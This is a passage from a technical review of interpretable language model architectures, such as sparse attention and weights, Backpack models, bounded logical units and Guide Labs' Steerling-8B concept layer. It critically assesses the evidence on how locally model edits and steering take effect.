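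Draye and colleagues cut OLMo-7B to 0.44% of its attention connections and GPT-2 to 0.22%. Loss rose slightly, from 2.24 to 2.29 in OLMo and from 3.48 to 3.50 in GPT-2, though the paper describes it as retained. The circuits needed to explain 90% of the model's preference for the right answer also shrank, with 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. In a task that involved copying a sequence of letters, GPT-2's circuit shrank from 61 heads to 9.

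Of the sparsity results here, this one comes from the largest whole model. But the method makes the attention connections between text positions sparse and leaves the weight matrices dense. Edits to facts usually target the MLP layers, where overlapping keys would still cause side effects. Sparser attention is more likely to help with edits to how a model moves information between positions, such as when it copies a quote type.

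Yan and colleagues make the weights sparse by approximating each matrix W as a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. Each column of A, with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. Replacing every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 this way gave a loss of 3.90, which brief further training reduced to 3.44. Their weight-sparse model trained from scratch reached 3.45 with the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for training from scratch, but it also relies on GPT-2's pretraining. So far, they have applied the method to only one matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model.

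### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues extend their method to dense models by training a sparse model alongside an unchanged dense one. At every attention and MLP layer, a pair of simple maps, called a bridge, translates activations from the dense model to the sparse one and back. To make the translation meaningful, training includes mixed runs, in which one model processes the text up to some layer and the other completes the remaining layers. The output is trained to match the dense model's own predictions.

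A developer could then find a readable channel in the sparse model and use it to steer the dense one. Suppose the channel for quote type has activation a in code with a double quote, and a′ in the same code with a single quote. The bridge has a vector r that says which direction in the dense model corresponds to this channel. The change to the dense model is

s(a′ − a) r

where s runs from 0 for no change to 1 for the full difference. Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer dense model. After a double-quoted string, the probability of a single quote rose steeply. In a second example, they tried to make the model treat a line ending in `return True` as if it began with `while`, so that a colon would follow. The probability of a colon rose, though less steeply.

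The result shows that a readable channel can supply a direction that works in a dense model. But the dense model still has superposition, so r may overlap with directions for unrelated features. Gao and colleagues measured the intended effect but not the side effects, and they didn't compare r with an ordinary steering vector.

They suggest saving computation by building a bridge for only one area, such as deception or refusal. Editing would also be most interesting there, but those behaviours are far more complicated than matching quotes.

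### How much of this tests an edit

Very little of this evidence shows whether edits to sparse models stay local. The figures for 16 times smaller circuits and up to 97 times fewer connections measure the size of a mechanism, which affects how many places an editor has to change. Locality depends on how many other behaviours share those places, and even a small circuit can be shared by many. The bridge experiments test steering but don't measure damage to other behaviours. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim do change the weights themselves and measure the effects across ordinary text, but they start with a weight and find out what depends on it, whereas an editor starts with a behaviour.

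A related design with sparse activations but dense weights provides some evidence on interventions. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active at a time. One neuron responded to hunger. For a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to do, the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. Making the neuron's activation strongly negative sharply reduced this probability and raised the probability of verbs like "spin" and "wonder". The neuron clearly contributes to this prediction, but they tested the intervention on only this one example.

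Yan and colleagues come closest to properly testing a weight edit. They used one of their sparse units to change a matrix in the original, dense GPT-2 so that the model would favour "down" over "left" more strongly after "The opposite of up is". The edit has the same form as ROME's, except that the unit's sparse input vector determines which other inputs it affects. At the strongest setting, the odds of "down" against "left" rose from about 26:1 to about 32:1. On seven unrelated prompts, the predictions changed by a KL divergence of only 0.00004.

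For the same effect, the edit using the sparse unit did less damage than one using a random unit or a small round of fine-tuning. But a plain edit that used the prompt's own activations instead did better than all three. The test used only one prompt, which the model already answered correctly, so it is weak evidence either way. Still, it suggests that the simplest edit to an ordinary model can beat one guided by sparse structure. None of these studies ran the most important test for sparse training, which is to make the same weight edit in a weight-sparse model and a dense one of equal loss.

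## Training individual units to be readable and editable

Sparse weights limit how many connections a unit has, but they don't determine what it detects. Some designs constrain the unit itself so that it represents something a developer could find and change. The designs below need no human labels. The model learns from ordinary text, and researchers work out afterwards what each part represents.

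### Backpack models

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) proposed an early design of this kind in *Backpack Language Models*. A Backpack gives each word in its vocabulary 16 sense vectors, which capture different aspects of how the word affects what comes next. One sense of "science" favours "fiction", for example, and another favours "experiments". To make a prediction, a transformer reads the text so far and gives a weight to every sense of every word in it. The model then adds up the weighted vectors,

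o = Σ αc

where c is a sense vector and α is its weight. The output matrix turns the sum o into a score for each possible next word.

Only the weights depend on context, so changing a sense vector pushes predictions in the same direction wherever its word appears and doesn't affect text without that word.

To make a Backpack associate the MacBook with HP instead of Apple, the researchers changed each of the word's sense vectors. If r and a are the output vectors for "Apple" and "HP", both scaled to length 1, the new sense vector is

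c′ = c + (c · r)(a − r)

A sense that favoured Apple with strength 3 now favours HP with strength 3, and a sense unrelated to Apple stays the same. If r and a overlap, a little of the old association remains. In one sample, the edited model mentioned the MacBook's form factor and then went straight on to HP's plans for Linux computers. The only evidence for the edit is a few samples like this. The edit also can't work in reverse, because a prompt such as "HP's best-known laptop is the" doesn't contain "MacBook", so the model would answer it as before.

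Hewitt and colleagues did measure the effect of a different edit. The tenth sense of many job titles carried a gender stereotype. In sentences such as "My CEO said that", the more likely pronoun of "he" and "she" was on average 4.34 times as probable as the other. Setting that sense to zero reduced the ratio to 2.88, and tuning the reduction for each job brought it to 2.16. In an ordinary transformer, removing a gender direction from the job title's embedding reduced the ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72. These ratios measure the edits' efficacy but not their locality.

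The largest Backpack had 170 million parameters and about the same loss as a 124-million-parameter transformer. It scored 76.3% on a grammar test, compared with the transformer's 81.9%.

### Fine-tuning a few senses

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, tested whether this structure helps when nobody picks the senses by hand. For each edit, the researchers gave a model one plain statement, such as one naming the capital of Mauritius, and tested it on natural paragraphs that require the same knowledge. Their six datasets also covered company chief executives, recent events, stereotypes, pronouns and verb agreement. They rejected any edit that raised the model's loss on general text by more than a set limit.

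Sense finetuning selects about ten sense vectors that matter more for the example than for general text, and trains only those. Under the strictest limit, it raised the Backpack's average success rate by 4.8 percentage points. Fine-tuning all the weights raised it by 0.3 points, and LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weight matrices, raised it by 0.1. More than three-quarters of the 4.8 points came from pronouns and verb agreement. The gain was 2.6 points on capitals and 1.6 on chief executives.

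Those figures compare methods within one Backpack, so they don't show that a Backpack is easier to edit than an ordinary model. To make that comparison, the researchers used GPT-J, which is 35 times as large. They edited the Backpack, measured how the edit changed its scores for the next word, and added those changes to GPT-J's scores. The table gives the average gain in success rate, in percentage points.

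| Allowed rise in general loss | Fine-tune all of GPT-J | Fine-tune GPT-J with LoRA | Add the Backpack's change to GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.01% | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.001% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The Backpack's advantage appears only when almost no side effect is acceptable, and even then an ordinary editor may do better on facts. With the 0.01% limit, MEMIT on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model gained 21.0 points on capitals and 21.8 on chief executives, against 6.4 and 1.0 for GPT-J with the Backpack's change. But that version of MEMIT was given the words that named the subject. Without them, it gained only 2.7 and 1.7 points.

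### Units that compute "and" and "and not"

A Backpack makes words editable but leaves the transformer that weights them as opaque as any other. Mark Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, redesigned the units inside the transformer. Ordinary MLP units often use an activation function called GELU, which has no upper limit. An activation of 3.7 has no fixed meaning. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) replaces it with two numbers that must lie between 0 and 1:

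A = σ(a · x) and B = σ(b · x)

where x is the layer's input, a and b are learned vectors, and σ squeezes any number into that range. From each pair the layer computes A × B, read as "A and B", and A × (1 − B), read as "A and not B". If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72. Attention values get the same treatment, and the number of parameters stays the same.

Each unit can learn to write anything into the residual stream. Oskin (2026) also tried constraining the output of attention heads so that it would always translate into words, but reports in *Legible-by-Construction* that those heads ignored their input and simply promoted common words.

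### Why the penalty kills units

A reader learns little from a value of 0.5, so Oskin adds a penalty of v(1 − v) for each of the values A and B. The penalty is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. When Oskin applied it to the MLP units, most of them got stuck at one value. Only 2% had values near 0 or 1 that also changed with the input, and the model's predictions got worse.

A short calculation helps explain this. Write μ for a unit's average value over many inputs and var for its variance. The average of v² is var + μ², so

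E[v(1 − v)] = E[v] − E[v²] = μ(1 − μ) − var

| Behaviour of the unit | μ | var | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 1 for half of all inputs, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| 1 for 1% of inputs, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 − 0.0099 = 0 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 |

A unit that is always 0 carries no information, but it has the same penalty as a perfect detector that fires half the time.

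For a fixed μ, the penalty falls as the variance rises, so Oskin's description of it as a variance-minimizer isn't quite right. The problem is that a unit can also avoid the penalty if its μ moves to 0 or 1. The penalty pushes every value below 0.5 downwards, so a unit that ranges between 0.1 and 0.4 is pushed towards 0 on every input, unless it improves predictions enough to offset the push. Near 0, σ is almost flat, so training can barely move the unit back.

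Oskin's repair is a second penalty, proportional to

max(0, 1 − var/0.003)

A constant unit gets the full penalty, a unit with a variance of 0.0015 gets half, and a unit with a variance of 0.003 or more gets none, so the rare detector in the third row of the table is not penalized. The floor has to apply from the first training step because it is better at preventing units from dying than at reviving dead ones. With the floor, the share of decisive, responsive values rose from 2% to 25% in the MLPs and from 20% to 45% in attention.

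In the final version, each MLP unit also learns how much to blend its logical operation with an ordinary GELU. This raised the shares to 78% and 50%. The blend is partly a compromise, because models with more than about half of their MLP units fixed as logical operations became unstable late in training. In the final model, only about a fifth of the units were more than 90% logical.

The 78% figure should be treated with some caution because the variance floor uses the same threshold as the measure of success. Many units are just above that threshold, and the count can change by tens of percentage points between saved versions of one model. Values in the final model were within 0.1 of 0 or 1 about 90% of the time, which is a more stable measure.

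### What the constraint costs

All these models have 125 million parameters and 12 layers. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) gives the training recipe, a single pass through the about 8.9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The baseline is the same transformer with ordinary attention values and GELU units.

The published figures suggest that the model with the variance floor is slightly worse than the baseline, though Oskin describes their quality as equal. Its perplexity, which is the exponential of its loss, was 20.1 against the baseline's 19.0, a difference in loss of about 0.06 nats. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, its perplexity was 144 against the baseline's 109. It did slightly better than the baseline on grammar, at 81.9% against 80.7%.

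### The same edit in both models

Oskin made the same kind of edit in the bounded model and the ordinary one, a comparison close to the one that nobody has run for weight-sparse models. The edit adds a multiple of a word's embedding to a unit's output weights, so that the unit promotes the word whenever it fires. Oskin scaled each edit to have the same effect where the unit fires, then used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed where the unit doesn't fire.

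In the first three layers, this side effect was 1.4 times as large in the ordinary model as in the bounded one. The ratio was 2.9 in the next three layers, 184 in the seventh to ninth, and 52 in the last three.

Those large ratios depend on leaving out the positions where the unit fires. Over all positions, the divergence was 0.019 for the bounded model and 0.026 for the ordinary one, a ratio of only 1.4. The test largely measures how completely a unit switches off, because an edit to a unit's output weights has an effect in proportion to the unit's activation. The edit has no effect when the activation is exactly 0, but GELU is slightly negative for many inputs that should leave the unit off, so editing an ordinary unit still has some effect on those inputs.

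That is useful, but it differs from locality in factual editing, where the developer decides which answers should change. Here, the edit applies wherever the chosen unit already fires. To correct a model's answer about who runs Apple this way, a developer would need a unit that fires for every wording of the question and for little else. Oskin didn't test rephrasings or facts that follow from an edit.

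In the bounded model, decisive units were the best ones to edit. Editing units that were near 0 or 1 at least 90% of the time had a median side effect of 0.000045, compared with 0.017 for units that were near 0 or 1 less than half the time. Editing units with readable output, meaning that their output weights translated into a recognizable category of words, tended to have larger side effects (rank correlation 0.48). Hase et al. and Arad et al. found a similar gap between understanding a component and being able to edit it.

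### Editing a combination of concepts

Because each unit has two inputs, a developer can write a separate concept into each. Oskin used difference-of-means vectors to set one unit in the middle of the network to detect "king" with its A input and "France" with its B input. In new text, A × B reached 0.35 when both concepts were present and stayed at exactly 0 otherwise.

An ordinary unit with an adjustable threshold can sometimes require two features to be present together, although Oskin argues that it can't because it only adds up its evidence. If "king" and "France" each contribute 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the unit activates only when both are present. But an unusually strong "king" that contributes 2 passes the threshold alone. In the bounded unit, A can't exceed 1, so no amount of evidence for "king" can make up for the absence of "France".

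The demonstration covers one pair of concepts and measures only the unit's activation, but a working edit must also make the model produce the right text. Oskin found that adding the embedding of "France" to a late layer mostly made the model repeat the word. Adding a difference-of-means vector at a middle layer made "Paris" and "French" more likely, and brought the predictions closer to those the model makes after a real mention of France.

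### Separating units that fire together

The bounded model stored concepts redundantly, even though its units were readable. To change a concept, Oskin had to edit a group of units that fired together, and the median group had 562 units. Many later units take input from such a group, so stronger edits spread further.

Oskin therefore trained another version with a penalty on correlation. The penalty is the average of R² over every pair of values in a layer, where R is the pair's correlation across a batch of text. The reasoning is that sharing a unit between words creates correlation. For example, a unit that detects royalty and helps with both "king" and "queen" is active whenever either is relevant.

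| | Without the penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between values | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| Later units that read a concept, on average | 21 | 1.4 |
| Inputs needed to describe a unit | 2 | 15 |
| Units edited to change a concept | 562 | 1 |
| Decisive, responsive MLP values | 78% | 62% |
| LAMBADA accuracy | 23.2% | 23.9% |

Editing the single units had side effects of about 0.0001 regardless of the edit's strength, whereas the side effects of editing the groups rose from 0.002 to 0.014 as the edits got stronger. The units became easier to edit, although a smaller share of them met the standard for readability.

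The fall from 562 units to one does not prove that a concept is now held in a single unit, because Oskin identified each group by which units fired together, and the penalty directly discourages firing together. A concept could still be spread over many units that no longer fire together, and the count would not include them. Oskin concludes that the penalty spreads concepts more widely instead of concentrating them. If so, an edit to one unit may have small side effects partly because it changes only a small part of the concept.

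Representing related concepts separately may also make a model worse at handling new combinations of concepts. A model with a shared royalty unit can apply what it has learned about royalty to an unfamiliar kind of ruler, but a model that represents kings and queens separately might not. Oskin raises this possibility but measured quality only on familiar kinds of text. Edits could also generalize less well, since correcting a shared royalty unit would affect both kings and queens, while separate units would each need their own correction.

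### What one small model can show

Oskin trained each of these designs once, at one size, but later work by the same author shows that results can vary widely between runs. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), Oskin trained eight copies of the ordinary baseline from different random starting points. Five ended with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, but the other three reached 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The collapse that the variance floor repaired had raised perplexity to 23.2, so bad luck alone can do comparable damage. The calculation above and the count of dead units make it unlikely that luck explains the whole effect, but repeated runs would settle the question. The failed copies also scored higher on a measure of how well a unit's weights reveal what activates it, so a broken model can score as more readable than a working one.

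The later paper also weakens the case that precise edits need special units. Oskin installed a new association in one spare unit of an ordinary GELU model. The edit moved the target word from 578th place to first and increased loss on other text by 0.25%. A ROME-style update increased that loss about 40 times as much just to bring the word into the top ten. In a model with simple sigmoid units, which are easier to read but never fully off, the same edit affected every position and needed a second part to limit its effect.

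The July experiments are good evidence that training can change the extent of the unintended effects of editing one unit, even with model size and data held fixed. They can't show whether the advantage from training grows or shrinks in larger models.

### Simpler circuits without sparser weights

In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) found an exception to the common assumption in work on readable units that sparser means clearer. During training, their model processes each text twice, once normally and once with only the few most relevant units in each layer switched on, and it has to predict well both times. The researchers then remove the switching mechanism, which leaves a standard transformer.

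The tested models had 3.6 million parameters and were trained on simple children's stories. One task was to work out who receives something, as in "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". The circuit for this task had 79 connections in the ordinary model and between 30 and 70 in the self-ablating ones. In the self-ablating version examined most closely, automatically written descriptions of neurons also predicted the neurons' activity slightly better than in the ordinary model (an average score of 0.46 against 0.41).

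Yet the average size of the weights rose from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76, which Ferrao and colleagues interpret as less sparsity. That measure is indirect, because the average can rise even if the number of zero weights stays the same. Training also enforced one kind of sparsity by limiting how many units could be on at once. The result is therefore stronger evidence that simple circuits don't require small weights than that they don't require sparsity of any kind. Perplexity rose by 13 to 22%, and the researchers didn't try any edits.

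Oskin's attention experiments show more directly that extra sparsity can do harm. For the logical units, Oskin added a penalty that pushes A and B towards 0, on top of the penalty that makes them decisive. The share of these values that were firmly on fell from 12–19% to below 1%, and more units became constants. A × B is already near 0 unless both inputs are high, so pushing both down leaves a unit that almost never fires.

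## Building labelled concepts into the model

The designs in the previous section need no labels, but their units may not represent anything a person wants to edit. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved a similar limit in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. When several independent factors generate the data, no method can be sure of recovering them from unlabelled examples alone, because infinitely many mixtures of the factors fit the examples equally well.

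Take pictures of discs whose size x and brightness y vary independently, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Now define

a = (x + y)/√2 and b = (x − y)/√2

The variables a and b are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so a model that stores them can produce the same pictures, equally often, as one that stores x and y. But raising a to make the disc larger also makes it brighter. Labels for size would determine which description to use. A well-chosen assumption about the data might do so too, so the theorem doesn't rule out learning editable units without labels.

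Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. It predicts a list of labelled concepts from the input and computes its answer only from those predictions, so a person can correct a wrongly predicted concept and get a new answer.

A strict bottleneck loses any information that its list of concepts doesn't cover. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey interpretable designs in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* and describe hybrid versions that add a side channel for that information. They note that most such designs had been tested only at small or moderate scale. A 2024 protein language model used built-in concepts, but far fewer than the model described next.

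### Splitting the final hidden state

In February, Guide Labs announced Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, in *Steerling-8B* (2026). As of August, it was the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026). It is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one, but its concept layer also works in ordinary language models.

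A transformer normally passes its final hidden state h straight to the output matrix. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical report, explains, Steerling-8B first rebuilds it as a sum of three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The known part k̂ covers 33,732 labelled concepts, such as state elections or Mediterranean cuisine. Each concept has a learned vector K, and a small network computes the concept's activation k, between 0 and 1, from h. Multiplying each vector by its activation and adding the results gives k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … The discovered part û works the same way for 101,196 unlabelled concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) includes British spelling and typing errors among its examples. The residual ε is the rest of h.

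The output step is linear, so the score of any token splits in the same way. If w is the token's row of the output matrix,

score = k̂ · w + û · w + ε · w

and k̂ · w splits further into one term for each concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept for academic publishing has an activation of 0.8.

| Contribution to the score | "Publisher" | "problem" |
|---|---|---|
| Academic publishing | 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 | 0.8 × (−1.0) = −0.8 |
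| Other known concepts | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Discovered concepts | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Residual | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Total without academic publishing | 1.8 | 2.7 |

Before the edit, "Publisher" is e^1.9, or about 6.7, times as likely as "problem". After it, "problem" is about 2.5 times as likely as "Publisher". Part of that change is a side effect, because removing the concept also raised the score of "problem", an unrelated word. Guide Labs saw the same effect when it removed a real publishing concept, which promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". To avoid this, it subtracts a concept only from the tokens that the concept favours, which would leave the score of "problem" at 1.9 in this example.

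The three parts would add up to h exactly even if the concept vectors were random, because the residual ε is defined as whatever the other two parts leave over. An edit has to keep ε at its old value, since recomputing it would cancel the change. Only training makes the model use the concepts. During training, Guide Labs randomly zeroed part of the residual (at a rate of 10%, later 30%) so that the model couldn't rely on it.

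The developers also tried removing the residual from a smaller model. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, so they kept the residual. This seems to conflict with an earlier report. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a version without a residual and reported that it didn't sacrifice performance.

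Some concepts in the concept layer must overlap, because 134,928 vectors can't all be perpendicular in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Guide Labs nevertheless argues that the layer avoids superposition, since each concept has its own vector. The discovered concepts overlap especially heavily, because the model saves memory by building all their vectors from the same 256 directions. If those vectors all had length 1, the lower bound from the section on interference implies that the sum of squared overlaps between a discovered concept and the others would average at least 101,196/256 − 1, or about 394. At most 160 concepts contribute to a prediction in the final model, which limits the interference in normal use. An edit to one concept will still change the scores of tokens that overlapping concepts also affect.

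### Labels for a trillion tokens

A trillion tokens is too many to label by hand, so Guide Labs built a pipeline called Atlas, which extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into the list of concepts. It then trained a small model to apply the list to the whole training set, about 11 billion passages averaging roughly 110 tokens each.

To check the concept names, Guide Labs showed eight people the characteristic words of 34 concepts and asked them to rate how well different names fitted. Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, names written by other people scored 3.50, and the names of similar concepts, included as decoys, scored 2.72. Atlas's names seem sensible, but the study didn't test how often Atlas attaches the right concept to a passage.

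Training minimizes four losses at once:

L = L(prediction) + L(concept) + L(reconstruction) + L(independence)

The first is the ordinary loss for predicting tokens, computed from h̄. The second compares the activations with the labels. A label shows that a concept appears somewhere in a passage but not where, so the model first combines its activations across the tokens:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

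If the activation is 0.5 at two tokens and 0 at the rest, the probability for the passage is 0.75. The loss is low when this probability is near 1 for concepts on the passage's list and near 0 for the others.

The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to fill in what the labelled ones miss. It is the squared distance between û and h − k̂*, where k̂* is the known part computed from the labels instead of the model's own activations. The independence loss penalizes covariance between k̂ and û, so the discovered concepts don't duplicate the labelled ones.

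A concept can also pick up information that its label doesn't mention, a problem called leakage. In Guide Labs' example, a "sports" concept also encodes gender, so suppressing the concept would change both. To discourage leakage during training, the developers often fed the correct labels to the output in place of the model's activations. But no labels are available when people use the model, so the developers phased out this substitution by the end of training, which may have let some leakage back in.

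### Whether the cost grows

Guide Labs measured how much built-in concepts raise a model's loss by comparing ordinary transformers and diffusion models, each with and without concepts. At each of four compute budgets, it trained models of four to six sizes and estimated the lowest loss achievable with that budget. It concludes that concepts raise the loss by a small amount that stays constant with scale.

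The results support this over a narrower range than the three orders of magnitude the company describes. The compute budgets ran from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a 50-fold range, and those for models with and without concepts overlapped only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets, but there is no equivalent model without concepts to compare it with.

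The gap between models with and without concepts also narrowed as compute increased. According to the fitted curves, ten times as much compute lowered the loss of ordinary transformers by 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For diffusion models, the figures were 11% and 15%. The gap probably narrowed because the list of concepts stayed the same size while the models grew. The concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters at the 10-million scale but makes up only 4% of Steerling-8B. This is a good sign for larger models, though these fits can't show what happens once the layer's size no longer matters.

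Guide Labs used the small models to predict a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was 2.72. The gap could mean that the performance penalty does grow with model size, but the large run also used different data and, for most of training, a masking schedule that Guide Labs later judged too aggressive.

The company also compared Steerling-8B with open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. The last column below leaves out GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

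| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average on seven benchmarks (%) | Average without GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 |

Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the other models' average, as Guide Labs reports. Its lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, where it benefited from extra mathematics late in training. LLaDA, also a diffusion model, scores ten points higher with only about twice the compute. The table shows that a model with built-in concepts can be reasonably capable, but it doesn't isolate how much the concepts reduce its capability, because the models also differ in data and training.

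### Four measures of readability

Guide Labs tracked four measures on the models with concepts and used the small ones to predict Steerling-8B's values.

| Measure | What it captures | Better if | Predicted for Steerling-8B | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Error in detecting which labelled concepts a passage contains | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Covariance between the known and discovered parts | lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
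| Concept contribution | Share of a token's score that comes from concepts, not the residual | higher | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Concept alignment | How well the tokens a concept promotes match its label, rated from 1 to 5 by a language model | higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

All four improved with compute, in both ordinary and diffusion models. The August version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* adds that concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with more parameters, while alignment improved mainly with more training text, and that no single model size was best for everything.

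That version also makes the independence result look less impressive. Steerling-8B did better than the prediction from total compute, as the table shows. But a second fit, using parameters and tokens separately, matched the small models more closely and predicted 0.62, well below the actual 1.55.

Readability didn't improve steadily during Steerling-8B's training run. Independence loss stayed near zero for the first two-thirds of pretraining and then rose sharply, peaking around 2.7. Alignment came close to 4 in the first third and then slipped to 3.73. Guide Labs attributes the rise in independence loss to the masking schedule and the gradual switch from labels to the model's own activations. The problem hadn't appeared in its small trial runs. Ismail and colleagues had earlier tested three model sizes and found that independence improved as models grew, but the accuracy of concept detection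 stayed flat.

Concept contribution is easy to misread because it adds up the absolute sizes of the three parts, so large terms that cancel still count. If known concepts contribute 10 to a score, discovered concepts −9 and the residual 1, the measure is 19/20, or 95%, even though the score is only 2 and half of it comes from the residual. The measure also counts discovered concepts, which have no labels, so a value of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of a prediction passes through concepts that people named in advance.

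### Steering towards a concept

None of these measures involves an edit. Guide Labs tested edits by steering the model in the ordinary way, from a chosen layer onwards, rather than by simply removing a term as in the example above. The steering direction was the concept's own vector K, learned in training, instead of one that researchers estimated afterwards. Guide Labs set a different strength for each concept so that the largest direct effect on any token's score was the same for all of them.

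For each of 72 randomly chosen concepts, the model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. Mistral Small 3.1, another language model, then gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality.

| Condition | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompt describing the concept | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
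| Steering after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering after further training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did but produced worse text. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer at any strength. Guide Labs' explanation is that the model was never trained with injected concepts, so it had no way to respond to them.

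The developers trained the model to respond to injected concept vectors. They prepared about 400 million tokens with labels on individual tokens instead of whole passages, and injected a concept's vector wherever its label applied. One new loss, −log k, rewarded a high activation for the injected concept. Another rewarded giving more probability to words typical of that concept. They kept the ordinary prediction loss so that the text would stay coherent.

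To isolate the effect of the steering practice, they ran a shorter version of this stage with and without it. The practice raised the concept score only slightly, from 1.208 to 1.244, but raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139. Scores on five general benchmarks changed by less than two points. This is evidence that training can reduce a side effect of steering without a visible loss of ability. But it comes from a single pair of runs, and even the final model's steering score (1.148) only roughly matched prompting's score before the further training (1.156).

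The judge's instructions, printed in an appendix, base the quality score on fluency, coherence and readability. A steered text could therefore contain false statements or drift into a neighbouring topic and still get full marks. The test also doesn't check whether steering changes answers to unrelated questions, so it measures efficacy and one side effect but not locality.

Guide Labs reports steering scores only for Steerling-8B. Its scaling curves show how loss and readability change with size, but not whether edits do less damage in larger models. The company already has small models of several sizes, with and without concepts. It could test this directly by steering both kinds towards the same concept until the effect is equal, then comparing the damage.

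### An outside test on medical cases

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Steerling-8B on 400 descriptions of patients, half written by a physician and half from real messages. The model had to recognize which cases were dangerous. It recognized 47 of the 132 dangerous cases that the physician wrote.

For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts most closely associated with correctly detecting that kind of danger, then changed their activations directly in the concept layer. The best of their fixed settings corrected 17 of the 85 misses but spoiled 25 of the 47 correct detections. Changing random concepts did about the same, correcting 26 and spoiling 29. The best setting turned the relevant concepts off, which should have made the model miss more cases if its decisions had depended on them.

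Setting 20 concept activations to zero reversed more than half of the correct answers. It should have changed almost nothing if, as Basu and colleagues suggest, the concepts contribute too little to the output for such edits to matter. They point out that 99.92% of activations were below 0.01. Random sampling could explain the reversals. Basu and colleagues generated the original answers by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities, and they mention switching to the most likely token only for two methods they tried on another model. If they also sampled Steerling-8B's edited answers, a tiny change in one token's probability could have changed the rest of the answer. The reversals would then be poor evidence of how much damage the edits did.

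The failure to correct mistakes is harder to dismiss. Raising the concepts to levels typical of successful cases did no better, correcting 19 misses and spoiling 24 detections. In the same study, an ordinary steering vector in Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with no built-in concepts, corrected 19 of 79 misses and spoiled only 4 of 65 detections. The comparison somewhat favours the ordinary model, because the researchers computed the vector from the same cases they tested it on. They also edited Steerling-8B's concept layer, although Guide Labs had trained the model to handle concepts injected into earlier layers. Still, this is a poor result for the simplest kind of edit the design is supposed to allow.

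### Routes around the labelled concepts

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do have some effect, because each active concept adds a term to the output score and removing the term changes the score. But a concept may play little part in how the model reached its decision, and the two unlabelled parts can carry the same information, since the independence loss discourages only linear overlap between the parts. The theorem at the start of this section also applies to the discovered concepts, which have no labels to tie them to anything a person would recognize.

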